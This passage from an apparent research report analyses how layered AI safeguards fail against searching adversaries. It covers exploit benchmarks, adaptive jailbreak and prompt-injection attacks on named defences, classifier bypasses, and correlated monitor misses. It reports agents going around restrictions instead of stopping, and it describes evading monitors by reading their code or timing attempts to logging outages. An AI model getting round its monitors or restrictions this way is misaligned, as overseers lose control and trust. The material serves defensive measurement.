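All of this assumes that the adversary is about as good at comparing routes as the defender. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley disputed that assumption for ordinary internet crime. Most people neglect most security advice, yet most come to no harm in any given year, which is hard to explain if attackers always find the weakest link. Florêncio and Herley argued that a criminal who attacks millions of people can't profitably look for each one's weak point. Some people use their dog's name as a password, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth. The criminal therefore tries the same attack on everyone, and the takings depend on how well the whole population defends itself, which makes the defence closer to total effort than to weakest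 link.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calculated how hard it is to find profitable victims. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the criminal needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among other users. Signs that good are rare. Mammograms, after decades of refinement, come back positive about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. With weaker signs, the criminal must leave most profitable victims alone.

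This explains well why most people are not robbed, but it offers an AI laboratory little reassurance. Herley accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate where the stakes are very high. A laboratory's attackers have already chosen their target, and an AI agent that works there doesn't have to find one. The argument applies to a laboratory only in that searching its systems for a weak route also takes effort, so an adversary might miss it.

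The running example shows how much that could help. Let q be the probability that the adversary finds the side route. If it finds the side route it uses it, and otherwise it tries the main route, so its success rate is

q × 2% + (1 − q) × 0.1%.

With q at 10%, the total risk is 0.29%, and about two-thirds of it still comes from the side route. The company could add a fourth layer to the main route, reducing the risk on that route from 0.1% to 0.01%, or remove the file-sharing tool, leaving a total risk of 0.1% whatever q is. The fourth layer is the better choice only if q is below about 4.5%. Defenders therefore need to be very sure that nobody will find a weak route before ignoring it, at least when it is this much easier to get through than the main route.

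### What happens when search gets cheaper

AI can do the work of searching, and the price of such work is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold per year. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The main measurements cover three years, and rougher evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

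If the criminal's costs in Herley's example fell at the same rate, then after one year only 1 attack in 260 would need to pay off, and a sign 38 times as common among profitable victims as among other people would be good enough. After two years, the sign would need to be only about three times as common. After three, the criminal could attack people at random and still make money.

That is an upper limit on the effect, because AI does not make every part of a crime cheaper. Herley points out that stealing a bank password is often easier than getting the money, since banks reverse fraudulent transfers and thieves need accomplices to move the funds before that happens. A score on a chess puzzle or a physics test also does not directly measure skill at finding weak points. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall about 75-fold per year when a level of performance is new, but less than 5-fold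 per year two years later.

Some evidence suggests that mass cybercrime has not surged yet. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This fits Herley's view that finding weak points is only one of a criminal's problems. But three months is a short period, and a poll of the general public would not detect attacks on a few laboratories.

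Defenders can also search with less effort. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious software vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. This was roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws and turning them into attacks. Disclosure lets owners repair the flaws, but attackers can also use it to find flaws that haven't been repaired yet.

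For a single company, cheaper search mainly raises q. Suppose one of a company's 100 old tools is a weak side route, and an adversary can afford to examine four of the tools. If the price of examining a tool falls 13-fold, the same budget covers 52 tools, and q rises from 4% to 52%. In the running example, this would raise the adversary's success rate from about 0.18% to 1.1%, even though every layer works as well as before.

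### How well AI models find other routes

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 known flaws in real software, including a browser engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack and read a secret value that only a successful attacker could reach. The developers had switched off the models' safety filters for the test, and the software's standard protections were also off in the main runs.

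Claude Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, using the intended flaw in 157 and another route in 69. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obtained 210 secrets, 90 of them by another route. Usually the agent had come across a better flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for a new one from scratch. Nobody had asked the agents to compare routes, so this is fairly direct evidence that they search for other routes when the assigned one is hard.

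An AI judge decided which flaw each agent had used. For the Mythos Preview runs, the judge was another Claude model, which agreed with human experts on 56 of the 58 cases they checked. Both times it was wrong, it credited the intended flaw when the agent had used a different one, so 69 is, if anything, slightly too low.

Wang and colleagues then turned on the standard protections and had each model repeat the tasks where it had succeeded using the intended flaw.

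| Model | Successes with protections off | Successes when repeated with protections on | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The protections were the same for every model, so their miss rate depends on which model is attacking. A defender who had tested them only against the four weaker models would have estimated that rate at zero. The table probably overstates somewhat how well the protections work, because each model had one new attempt at each task, and some of those attempts would have failed by chance even with the protections off.

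The time limit and the use of one model at a time also lower these counts. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept finding new attacks well after the second hour, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. The models also succeeded on different tasks, so Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together solved 186 within two hours, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview alone. An outside attacker can use several models, so a defender who tests with only the best one will miss some routes that attacker would find.

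A second benchmark, ExploitBench, shows how suddenly a layer can lose its value. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. V8 has a sandbox meant to contain an attacker who has already exploited a flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the only model tested that could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did for more than half of the flaws. Counting its best result over several attempts, it took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41. No other model did that even once with the benchmark's standard tools. Testing the sandbox against every earlier model would have given a company little warning.

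Both sets of results date from May 2026, when Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The 29% in the table is therefore likely to rise unless the protections improve.

Attacking software on request is different from breaking a company's own rules, and an agent that can find another route may not take it. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases from ordinary work, and in most of them Claude went around a restriction instead of stopping.

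### Routes that nobody listed

A shortest-path calculation considers only the routes on the graph. Adding a forgotten route can make the easiest one easier but never harder, so even if every miss rate is correct, the real protection may be weaker than calculated but not stronger. If the company in the running example left the file-sharing tool off its list, it would underestimate the searcher's success rate by a factor of 20.

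In ExploitGym, 31% of the secrets that Mythos Preview obtained and 43% of those that GPT-5.5 obtained came by a route that was not part of the task. These shares would probably be lower on a well-maintained system, because the benchmark uses old software that may contain other flaws described in the models' training data. But they might be higher if the agents had more than two hours and were trying to find as many routes as possible.

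Routes are easier to list at a nuclear site than in software. An intruder has to cross every boundary around the target somewhere, and since the analyst lists the walls as well as the doors, it is hard to leave a route out. The analyst can still miss jumps, but can look for them by walking round the building. Software has no physical layout that limits the routes in this way. Two systems that look far apart on a diagram may share a password, and a new connection can appear whenever somebody installs a tool or grants an exception.

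Experts can find some of the missing routes by working through attack scenarios around a table, as the nuclear course recommends, or by setting AI agents to look for them. Neither method shows that the list is complete, so it matters where the defender adds a block or a check. Removing the file-sharing tool closes one known route. Withdrawing the agent's access to confidential files, or checking everything that leaves the company's network, also covers routes that nobody has thought of, as long as they pass through the same point. Some routes may avoid that point, for example if the files also exist in a backup that the agent can read, or if one office has its own internet connection.

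## Measuring how often a layer fails against an adversary that adapts

The calculations so far assume each layer's miss rate is known. In practice somebody has to measure it, usually by testing the layer on a fixed set of harmful attempts and counting how many get through. This works for accidents if the test set resembles them, but it can badly understate the risk from an adversary that searches.

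Suppose a test of a monitor contains ten types of attack in equal numbers. The monitor misses 1% of each of the first nine types and 60% of the tenth. Its average miss rate is (9 × 1% + 60%) / 10 = 6.9%, but a searcher who discovers the tenth type will use only that type and get through 60% of the time. Discovering it takes little effort, since a searcher who knows nothing about the monitor and tries each type once has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

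The average also depends on the mix of types in the test. If the tenth type made up 1% of the test instead of 10%, the same monitor's average miss rate would be 1.6%. An average can also rank two monitors wrongly. A monitor that misses none of the first nine types and 65% of the tenth has a lower average, 6.5%, but the searcher does better against it.

In the running example, each of the main route's three layers misses 10% of attempts. If those are averages, and one kind of attempt gets past each layer 60% of the time, all three layers will miss that kind about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), even if they fail independently. The main route would then be weaker than the side route, assuming the side route's 2% miss rate doesn't also rise to 22% or more against some kind of attempt.

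### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured this gap for twelve defences of language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read.

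The original papers on most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, and Data Sentinel reportedly missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded. They then used automated attackers that learned from the result of each attempt.

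| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
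| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Some of the gap comes from persistence alone. One automated attacker had 160 tries at each target, in 32 sessions of five. A defence that missed a random 2% of attempts would have a 96% chance of letting at least one of the 160 through, even if the attacker learned nothing. The attackers also learned from their attempts. Against Data Sentinel, one of them failed almost completely at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and rapidly improved them.

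Unlike many outsiders, the attackers also had plenty of computing power, and those attacking the filters could see how confident each filter was as well as whether it had flagged the attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so the table doesn't measure the risk from an ordinary user. Still, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge with only limited information about the systems. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, who were far more numerous, collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

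MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked but only 5% when the attacker did, so most of its protection depended on secrecy. An agent that can read its own monitor's code is in the same position as the attacker who knew how MELON worked.

### Safeguards in commercial use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check conversations with Claude and block those that would help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by offering rewards to testers who could find a single attack that worked on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

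| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attempts per high-risk attack | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Checks them together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Uses Claude's internal activity for the first check | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

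Testers found four attacks on the first version that worked on all eight questions, and needed 27 hours on average to find one. They found only one such attack on the second version, which took 100 hours. They spent about 1,736 hours on the last version without finding one that worked on all eight questions, and the only high-risk attack they found took 30 hours.

The last version looks best, but one successful attack is very little evidence. If it were only as strong as the third version, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The evidence is stronger that the last version is more efficient, needing about an eighth as much computation as the third.

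The figure of 1 in 198,000 measures how hard an attack was to find, so a defender cannot use it as a miss rate in a route calculation. Once someone finds an attack, they can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness, and during that time the layer may miss most of what they send.

The result also depends on who does the testing. No tester in the reward program found an attack on the third version that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) then introduced a fully automated attack that found broadly effective jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers, although the attacker learned only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that this attack evaded Anthropic's deployed biology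 classifier 92–100% of the time on 25 harmful prompts, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier protected. One of those models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Cunningham and colleagues built their last version.

The attack also reduced the models' capability by less than 5%. Attacks often reduce it more. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two older kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attack that gets past a layer but ruins the answer does less harm, so counting evasions alone can overstate the danger.

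The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break an AI system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that they had broken every system they had tested by December 2025, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Davies also found that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, a difference that a single figure for the whole model would hide.

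In 2026 the institute's testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in what was probably the same test, one attack worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

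The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did worse against an adaptive attacker than in a fixed test. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that they blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever it was blocked succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

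The US government learned within three days of the release that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, and says that a new classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time. That figure is again a fixed-set result for one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one. The new classifier also raises more false alarms in routine programming.

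OpenAI has published results from both fixed and adaptive tests. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Comparisons on fixed sets can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed set came from attackers told to break earlier models, so those models would be expected to score lower. For its adaptive tests, OpenAI therefore gives a worst-case figure for each attacker budget. With n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n.

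The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections collected from earlier contests. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% could mean that each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success in every scenario, in which case at least one of 150 attempts would succeed 59% of the time. It could also mean that the model always fails in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case more attempts of the same kind would not raise the rate. A defender needs success rates for several different numbers of attempts to distinguish these possibilities. Because the attacks came from a fixed collection, even those results would measure the effect of persistence but not of adaptation.

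### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a layer stops all n attempts in a test. If the attempts are independent and the layer's true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. If the layer stops all of 300 attempts, its miss rate is probably below 1%, and if it stops all of 3,000, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

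In the running example, supporting the claim that the side route's filter misses no more than 2% of attempts would take about 150 attempts with no misses. Supporting the main route's 0.1% directly would take 3,000 attempts against all three layers together, with none getting through. Companies rarely run that many realistic attempts from start to finish, so they usually test the layers one at a time and multiply the miss rates, which again assumes that the layers fail independently.

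The bound holds only for attempts drawn the same way as those in the test. For example, a layer might stop every attack of nine types but miss 60% of attacks of a tenth type. If the test leaves out the tenth type, 3,000 attempts without a miss give an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate, yet an adversary that finds that type still gets through 60% of the time. Including a few examples of the tenth type may not help much. If 1 attempt in 1,000 is of that type, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 55% chance of showing no misses.

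The attempts also have to be independent. The defender may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of ten attacks than from ten attempts, and if the layer stops all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 26%.

The same arithmetic works for hours of searching. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent 1,736 hours on the last version without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. If every hour had the same chance of success, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be about one such attack per 580 hours. This bound applies to testers like theirs, not to an automated attacker.

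Clean results from tests of a model's own conduct have the same limit. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted two services that it was not supposed to touch. Astra attacked neither service. OpenAI warns that this does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test covered only those two services in unusual tasks.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

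A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then serve billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that a small test would miss. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refused on one try might still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each request in the test, then uses the highest values to forecast the highest probability among many more requests.

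The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Let p be the highest failure probability expected among n requests. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, ln(−ln p) falls in a straight line as ln n rises. Since −ln p is the measure of strength used earlier, strength against the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

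In this made-up example, the first two rows come from a test and the others are forecasts:

| Number of requests | Strength against the worst request | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data was too low in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%, but a test that simply found no failures would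 give no forecast.

The method can also forecast a model's own misconduct. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does in real work.

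Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual requests can tilt it, and a small test may not reach far enough into the extremes for the line to be straight. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, much less than the increase from a test to billions of requests.

The more serious problem for a defender facing a searcher is that the method assumes future requests come from the same source as the test requests. In the example with ten types of attack, the line from a test containing only nine would describe the worst variations on those nine but not the tenth type. The adversaries in the misuse experiments also didn't adapt. The forecasts are therefore useful for accidents and for attackers who keep trying similar things, but a searcher who changes approach may succeed much more often than forecast.

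Defenders can also use the forecasts to plan adaptive tests. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many attempts by a cheap AI attacker and fewer attempts by a better one. They chose correctly 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when one option was more than a hundred times as effective as the other.

### Recording the conditions of a test

A miss rate is hard to use without knowing what the attacker knew. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see everything inside a model, those who see its scores and those who see only its final output. A tester standing in for an agent inside a company should have whatever that agent could read, which may include old design documents and the monitor's instructions.

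The defender should also record the testers' skill, tools, hours and attempts, and should measure the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. A weakness that takes an expert 100 hours to find but a novice five minutes to use becomes much more dangerous once somebody publishes it. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 separates the two, with one score for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and another for how much work it takes to turn it into a working attack.

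Finally, the record should include the false-alarm setting, because any filter can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything. Cunningham and colleagues set their first two versions to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, so that neither could look stronger just by being stricter. Anthropic made Fable 5 block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin. The later Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says it raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. If complaints about false alarms lead a company to loosen a filter after the test, the measured miss rate no longer applies.

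A useful entry for the monitor in the running example might read: "The monitor missed 10% of a fixed set of 500 attempts. It missed 60% of attempts that used the best attack found by two experts who had read its instructions and worked for 40 hours. It flagged 1% of harmless actions in both tests."

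## Checking whether the layers fail together

In the running example, the 0.1% figure for the main route assumes that the route's three layers fail independently. If they don't, the joint miss rate could be anything up to 10%, however carefully the company measured each layer.

### Correlated misses

For two layers that face the same attempt, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is exactly

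p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and positive if an attempt that gets past one layer is more likely than usual to get past the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to AI safeguards.

If two layers each miss 10% of attempts and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both layers miss 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of attempts, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The second layer stops 90% of all attempts but only 45% of those that get past the first.

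| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate of two 10% layers | Joint miss rate of two 1% layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between layers' misses increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. Compared with independent misses, a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, but multiplies it by about 11 if each layer misses 1%.

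Two layers' misses can also overlap completely when their correlation is modest, because ρ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate and p₂ the larger, the highest possible ρ is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For layers that miss 2% and 10% of attacks, this maximum is 0.43, and at that value the second layer misses every attack that the first one misses.

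With three layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three miss the same attempt. If every pair on the main route has ρ = 0.5, 5.5% of attempts get past both layers in any pair, but anywhere from 1% to 5.5% could get past all three. The side route's 2% lies inside that range, so the company could not tell which route is weaker without testing all three layers on the same attempts.

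### Common causes

Sometimes misses coincide because one fault disables several layers at once. For example, if the monitor and the reviewer both read the same log, neither will see anything when the logging service stops. Let γ be the probability that such a common cause is present. Suppose that every layer misses when it is present, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. The joint miss rate is then

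γ + (1 − γ)p₁p₂…pₙ

because with probability γ everything gets through, and the rest of the time an attempt still has to get past every layer. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, proves that this is also an upper bound if some layers keep working during the fault.

Each further layer shrinks the second term but leaves the first as it was. In this example, γ is 1% and each layer misses 10% of attempts when the common cause is absent:

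| Number of layers | Joint miss rate without a common cause | Joint miss rate with γ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

If the fault disables every layer, the joint miss rate stays above γ however many layers the company adds. A fourth layer that fails with the others lowers the rate only from 1.10% to 1.01%, whereas one that stops 90% of attempts whether or not the fault is present lowers it to 0.11%.

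Eslamimehr uses the same formula to show that a designer who wants to guarantee a joint miss rate δ has to establish that γ is no higher than δ and that the product of the layers' miss rates is no higher than (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). If δ is 0.1% and γ is 0.05%, three layers with 10% miss rates are not enough, but four are. If γ is 0.2%, no number of layers is enough, and the designer has to reduce γ. Eslamimehr lists shared training data, underlying models, content policies and infrastructure as likely reasons for layers to fail together.

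A searcher may also be able to time its attempts to coincide with the common cause of failure. If an agent can tell when the logging service is down, it can wait for the 1% of the time when every layer misses, like the patient attacker that Brown and Cox describe. All of its attempts then succeed, even though the average joint miss rate is about 1%.

### Why separately built layers fail together

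A designer might have separate teams build the layers, hoping to keep the layers from failing together. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers with the same hope proposed running several independently written versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote of their outputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this gives less protection than multiplication suggests. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions by programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

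p² + σ²

where p is the average of θ and σ² is its variance. The versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The programmers need not share an error, a textbook or a conversation.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. On half of all occasions, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and on the other half it has a 60% chance. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

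The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of input difficulty that they considered realistic, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and the very hardest make a tenth of programs fail. The average version fails 2 times in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion, but under this distribution it takes 17 versions to reach that rate.

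Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

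The same thing can happen to control layers. Suppose that 90% of harmful attempts are easy to recognise and 10% are hard, and that each of two layers misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers miss independently among attempts of the same difficulty, 3.25% of all attempts get past both, over three times the 1% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates. A searcher who sends only hard attempts gets past both layers about 30% of the time.

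Layers of different kinds can escape this, because one may catch the attempts that the other tends to miss. Suppose attempts come in two equally common types. One layer misses 1% of the first type and 19% of the second, and the other layer does the reverse. Each again misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.19%, about a fifth of what independence would give. A searcher gains nothing by choosing between the types, since 0.19% of either gets through. Eckhardt and Lee's model rules this out by assuming that all versions come from the same pool of programmers, who find the same inputs hard.

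Testing can make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between debugging each version of a program to make it more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. A company faces this trade-off if it improves its filter and its monitor on the same collection of known attacks. Both layers get better at catching those attacks, but any attack missing from the collection is likely to be hard for both.

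Experiments also cannot confirm very low joint miss rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that tests cannot justify assuming independent failures for software that must be extremely reliable. By the 3/n rule from the tests of single layers, confirming a joint miss rate below one in a billion would take three billion attempts with none getting through.

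Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini extended this work to security in 2004. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the common cause in security as the adversary, who can look for whatever the layers share. They add that the reliability models assume a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs after studying the defence. In the example with easy and hard attempts, the reliability models would give 3.25%, while the attacker's choice gives 30%.

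### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real layers miss the same harmful action. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a database, and 560 of these were labeled as actions to block. Yang ran every action past five layers. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

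| Pair of layers | Miss rates separately | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The second judge missed about half of what the first judge missed, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed only 12% of what the first judge missed, which is close to their overall miss rate. Adding the rules to the first judge was therefore more useful than adding the second judge, although the rules did worse than the second judge when tested separately.

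Yang expresses the same result as an equivalent number of independent layers, calculated by dividing the strength of the combination by the average strength of its layers. With actions sent to a human counted as misses, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together were worth only 1.65. The rules and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a DeepSeek model, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude models' did with one another. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that layers can fail together simply because they find the same cases hard. But Yang could not establish how much of the overlap came from difficulty, and the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method of measurement.

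A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it adds. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the missed actions that one more layer would catch. Over the four sets, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. An extra package of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught none of the actions that the three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught nine of them, although it missed 86% of harmful actions overall.

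These comparisons depend on whether a layer's referral of an action to a human counts as a catch. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is right only if a reviewer reads each referral in time and decides correctly, and Yang had no data on reviewers.

The gap between the two kinds of pair is fairly well supported, because it appeared again when Yang repeated the test with other versions of the Claude models. Individual miss rates changed a lot between versions, with one version of Claude Sonnet missing 95 harmful actions and another missing 21. The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true joint miss rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and none of the pairs passed the test for independence that Yang had set in advance.

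The result also depends on the rules fitting the task. All three collections came from the project that built the rules. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in the collection covering cloud services, which they were not written for. On a collection from another team, every layer missed most of the harmful commands, and the misses in pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

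Most importantly for a defender facing a searcher, no adversary adapted its attempts to the layers. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could word a harmful action so that it triggers none of them.

### Seven safeguards under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an adaptive attacker. They put seven safeguards around a language model and ran automated attacks three times using 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a filter for improbable text, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, and two probes that read the protected model's internal activity.

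The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which are small and date from 2023. The results therefore say little about the exact rates that a current commercial system would show. They are more useful for the distinction that Alotaibi and Ahmed draw between three quantities, all of which people loosely describe as layers failing together:

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
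|---|---|---|
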